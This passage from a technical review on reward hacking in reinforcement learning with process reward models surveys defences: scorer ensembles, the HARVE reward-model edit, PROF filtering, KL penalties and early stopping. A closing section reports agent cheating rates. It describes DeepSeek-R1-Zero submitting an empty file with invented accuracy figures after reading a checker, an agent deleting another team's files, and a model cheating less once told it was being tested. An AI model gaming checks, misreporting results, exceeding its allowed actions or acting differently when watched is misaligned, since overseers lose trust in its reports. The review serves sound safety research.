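When every step scores 0.9, a one-step solution earns 0.69 and a ten-step solution earns 0.35. The formula therefore discourages padding but also rewards the policy for merging steps. This incentive doesn't seem to have done much harm in the reported runs, which also rewarded correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 84.6% to 88.0% on MATH-500, while its solutions became much shorter.

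These results support the method as a way to train a small model with few resources, but they are weak evidence on whether a fixed PRM causes hacking, since no run compared it with an updated one. The paper measures reasoning quality by PRM score, the kind of score that training raised. It is also inconsistent about PRIME, which it describes in one place as avoiding reward hacking and in another as suffering from it.

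### Combining several scorers

An exploit that works on one scorer may fail on another. In *Helping or Herding?* (2024), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much combining scorers reduces hacking. They trained groups of reward models that differed in their random starting points, and combined the scores by averaging or by more cautious rules. The groups resisted hacking better than single models did. Groups whose members were pre-trained separately (pre-training is the long first stage of learning from general text) did better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning.

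No group of scorers eliminated reward hacking, because the members made some of the same mistakes. For example, they all overrated answers formatted as lists. The models were old and small, but shared errors are still a problem for newer scorers.

A small example with three PRMs shows the problem. The scores are invented.

| Response | PRM A | PRM B | PRM C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
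| Sound solution | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Exploit that fools only A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Empty opening that fools all three | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Both the average and the minimum of the three PRMs' scores rank the sound solution above the first exploit but below the empty opening. Another common rule subtracts a penalty when the scores differ, on the assumption that a difference means uncertainty. Here that rule slightly widens the empty opening's lead, because its scores span a range of only 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the sound solution.

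Later work tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *WARM* (2024), by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, averages the parameters of several reward models into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single reward model. The models must start from the same pre-trained network, the condition under which Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles less effective.

Scorers that measure different things are more likely to have different faults. Taking the lower of a correctness score and a chance-of-success score might block empty openings, which tend to score well only on correctness. But it would also reject some correct steps on hard problems.

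### Removing known exploits from a reward model

Retraining a scorer for every new exploit is expensive, and Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, propose an edit that needs no training. It works on scalar reward models, which give one number to a complete answer. Such a model turns the text into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and its last layer multiplies this by a fixed vector $w$:

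$$r = w^\top h$$

HARVE starts with pairs of answers to the same question, one good and one that uses a known trick, such as citing a false authority. It keeps the pairs for which the reward model prefers the trick, and averages the difference between the two hidden states. This gives one direction for each kind of trick. With $P$ as the projection onto all these directions together, the edited vector is

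$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

The strength α controls how much the edit removes. The average difference for each trick lies within the removed directions, so the edit multiplies the trick's average lead by exactly $1-\alpha$. If tricked answers led by 0.4 on average, setting α to 1 reduces the lead to zero, and setting it to 1.25 puts the good answers ahead by 0.1. This may explain why the chosen strength was above 1 for all eight reward models in the tests. At those strengths, HARVE makes the model penalise the features that go with the trick, rather than just ignore the trick.

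The team built a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs, and two lawyers helped write the professional questions. The table averages the published results for the eight models, which had 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. RM-Bench is a separate test that covers chat, programming, mathematics and safety.

| Reward model | Good answer preferred, targeted tricks (%) | Good answer preferred, RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
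| Original | 62.3 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the same tricks | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| Edited with HARVE | 86.2 | 61.7 |

The paper's own summary gives smaller gains over the original models, of 21.1 points on the targeted tricks and 2.4 on RM-Bench. On the targeted tricks, the edit does much better than fine-tuning by either measure. The RM-Bench gain is less evenly spread across models, with about half coming from one.

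Some abilities got worse: one 3-billion-parameter model fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics, and the smallest model fell from 44.2% to 37.1% on programming. The method risks this because a direction that separates tricked answers from good ones may also carry useful information.

These tests compare finished answers and don't involve PRMs. In principle, the same edit could apply to a PRM that ends in a similar layer, but a PRM that writes out its judgement has no single vector to change. The method also needs examples of each exploit in advance. A policy trained against the edited model could learn to exploit a direction that the edit didn't change.

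### Using the PRM without paying its score

Another option is to use the PRM only to choose which solutions the policy learns from. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) does this with PROF (PRocess cOnsistency Filter). The policy writes more solutions than training needs, and an answer check divides them into right and wrong. PROF keeps the right solutions with the highest average step scores and the wrong ones with the lowest, while balancing the two groups. The reward for each kept solution depends only on its answer.

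A wrong solution therefore can't earn a positive reward by getting a high score from the PRM. The paper reports accuracy more than 4% higher than when the PRM's scores were blended into the reward, along with better intermediate steps.

The PRM still affects what the policy learns. Suppose eight solutions are right, and the PRM overrates the style of four of them. If PROF keeps only those four, their style becomes more likely and the others' doesn't, although all eight had the same reward. PROF also discards wrong solutions with high step scores, so a wrong solution that convinces the PRM isn't penalized. Both effects are much weaker than that of rewarding step scores directly, but they also favor solutions that the PRM overrates.

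PROF depends on the answer check as much as ordinary training on final answers does, so it doesn't help with tasks that lack such a check.

### Staying close to the starting model and stopping early

A KL penalty acts on the policy instead of the scorer. It keeps the policy near its starting point, which also keeps the policy's text closer to the PRM's training data. But a small KL divergence can be enough for an exploit. For example, stopping after an empty opening requires a large change in probability at only one token position.

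Suppose the starting model would end its reply after the opening with probability 0.001, and the trained policy almost always does. The logarithm of the probability ratio is about 6.9, so a coefficient of 0.04 gives a KL penalty of 0.28. If the exploit raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.95, the gain of 0.45 exceeds the penalty. A coefficient of 0.1 would raise the penalty to 0.69, enough to cancel the gain, but it would also restrain genuine improvements that change many tokens.

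Early stopping limits how long the policy can exploit the scorer. In the overoptimisation experiments covered earlier, the true score rose before it fell, so the best model came from the middle of the run. To find that model, developers need a quality measure that the policy isn't trained on, and they need to save models often enough to recover it. When training collapses in five updates, as it did in PURE, saving a model every 50 updates could lose up to 49 updates of useful training.

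If training resumes from an earlier checkpoint with the same scorer and reward, the policy will probably find the exploit again because the incentive hasn't changed. Mixing in verified answers changes the incentive, though the two attempts with PURE's method gave different results.

### How often current models exploit evaluators

Measurements of finished models give some idea of how common exploitation remains among agents working in task environments with files, tests and tools. They don't measure PRMs, and a model's exploitation rate in these environments can't show how it would behave if trained on step scores.

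*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file recovery. The prompts didn't mention cheating or monitoring, and each task had an honest solution. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

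DeepSeek-V3 exploited the evaluation in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The models share the same architecture and pre-training, but all their later training differs, and Thaman does not attribute the gap to reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero was rewarded only for correct answers and format, so even a model trained on a simple reward can have a high exploit rate.

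The rates for individual task types deserve less weight. V3's rate on data processing is 0.4%, but a single exploit in ten instances of six steps each should give 1.7%.

Exploitation increased when the honest solution needed more work and the available exploits stayed the same, and no model's rate fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to be significant by itself. Restricting access to files, checking each step and making the grader stricter had a larger effect. Together, these protections cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before.

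The models in that benchmark are now old. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate varied widely among four models released in November 2026: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

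*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%. The interval for Opus 5.5 was 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. The benchmark also counts conduct unrelated to a grader, such as deleting another team's files to free disk space.

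A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a sentence saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, developers can't assume that a model that behaves well in an obvious test will behave as well in training or in use.
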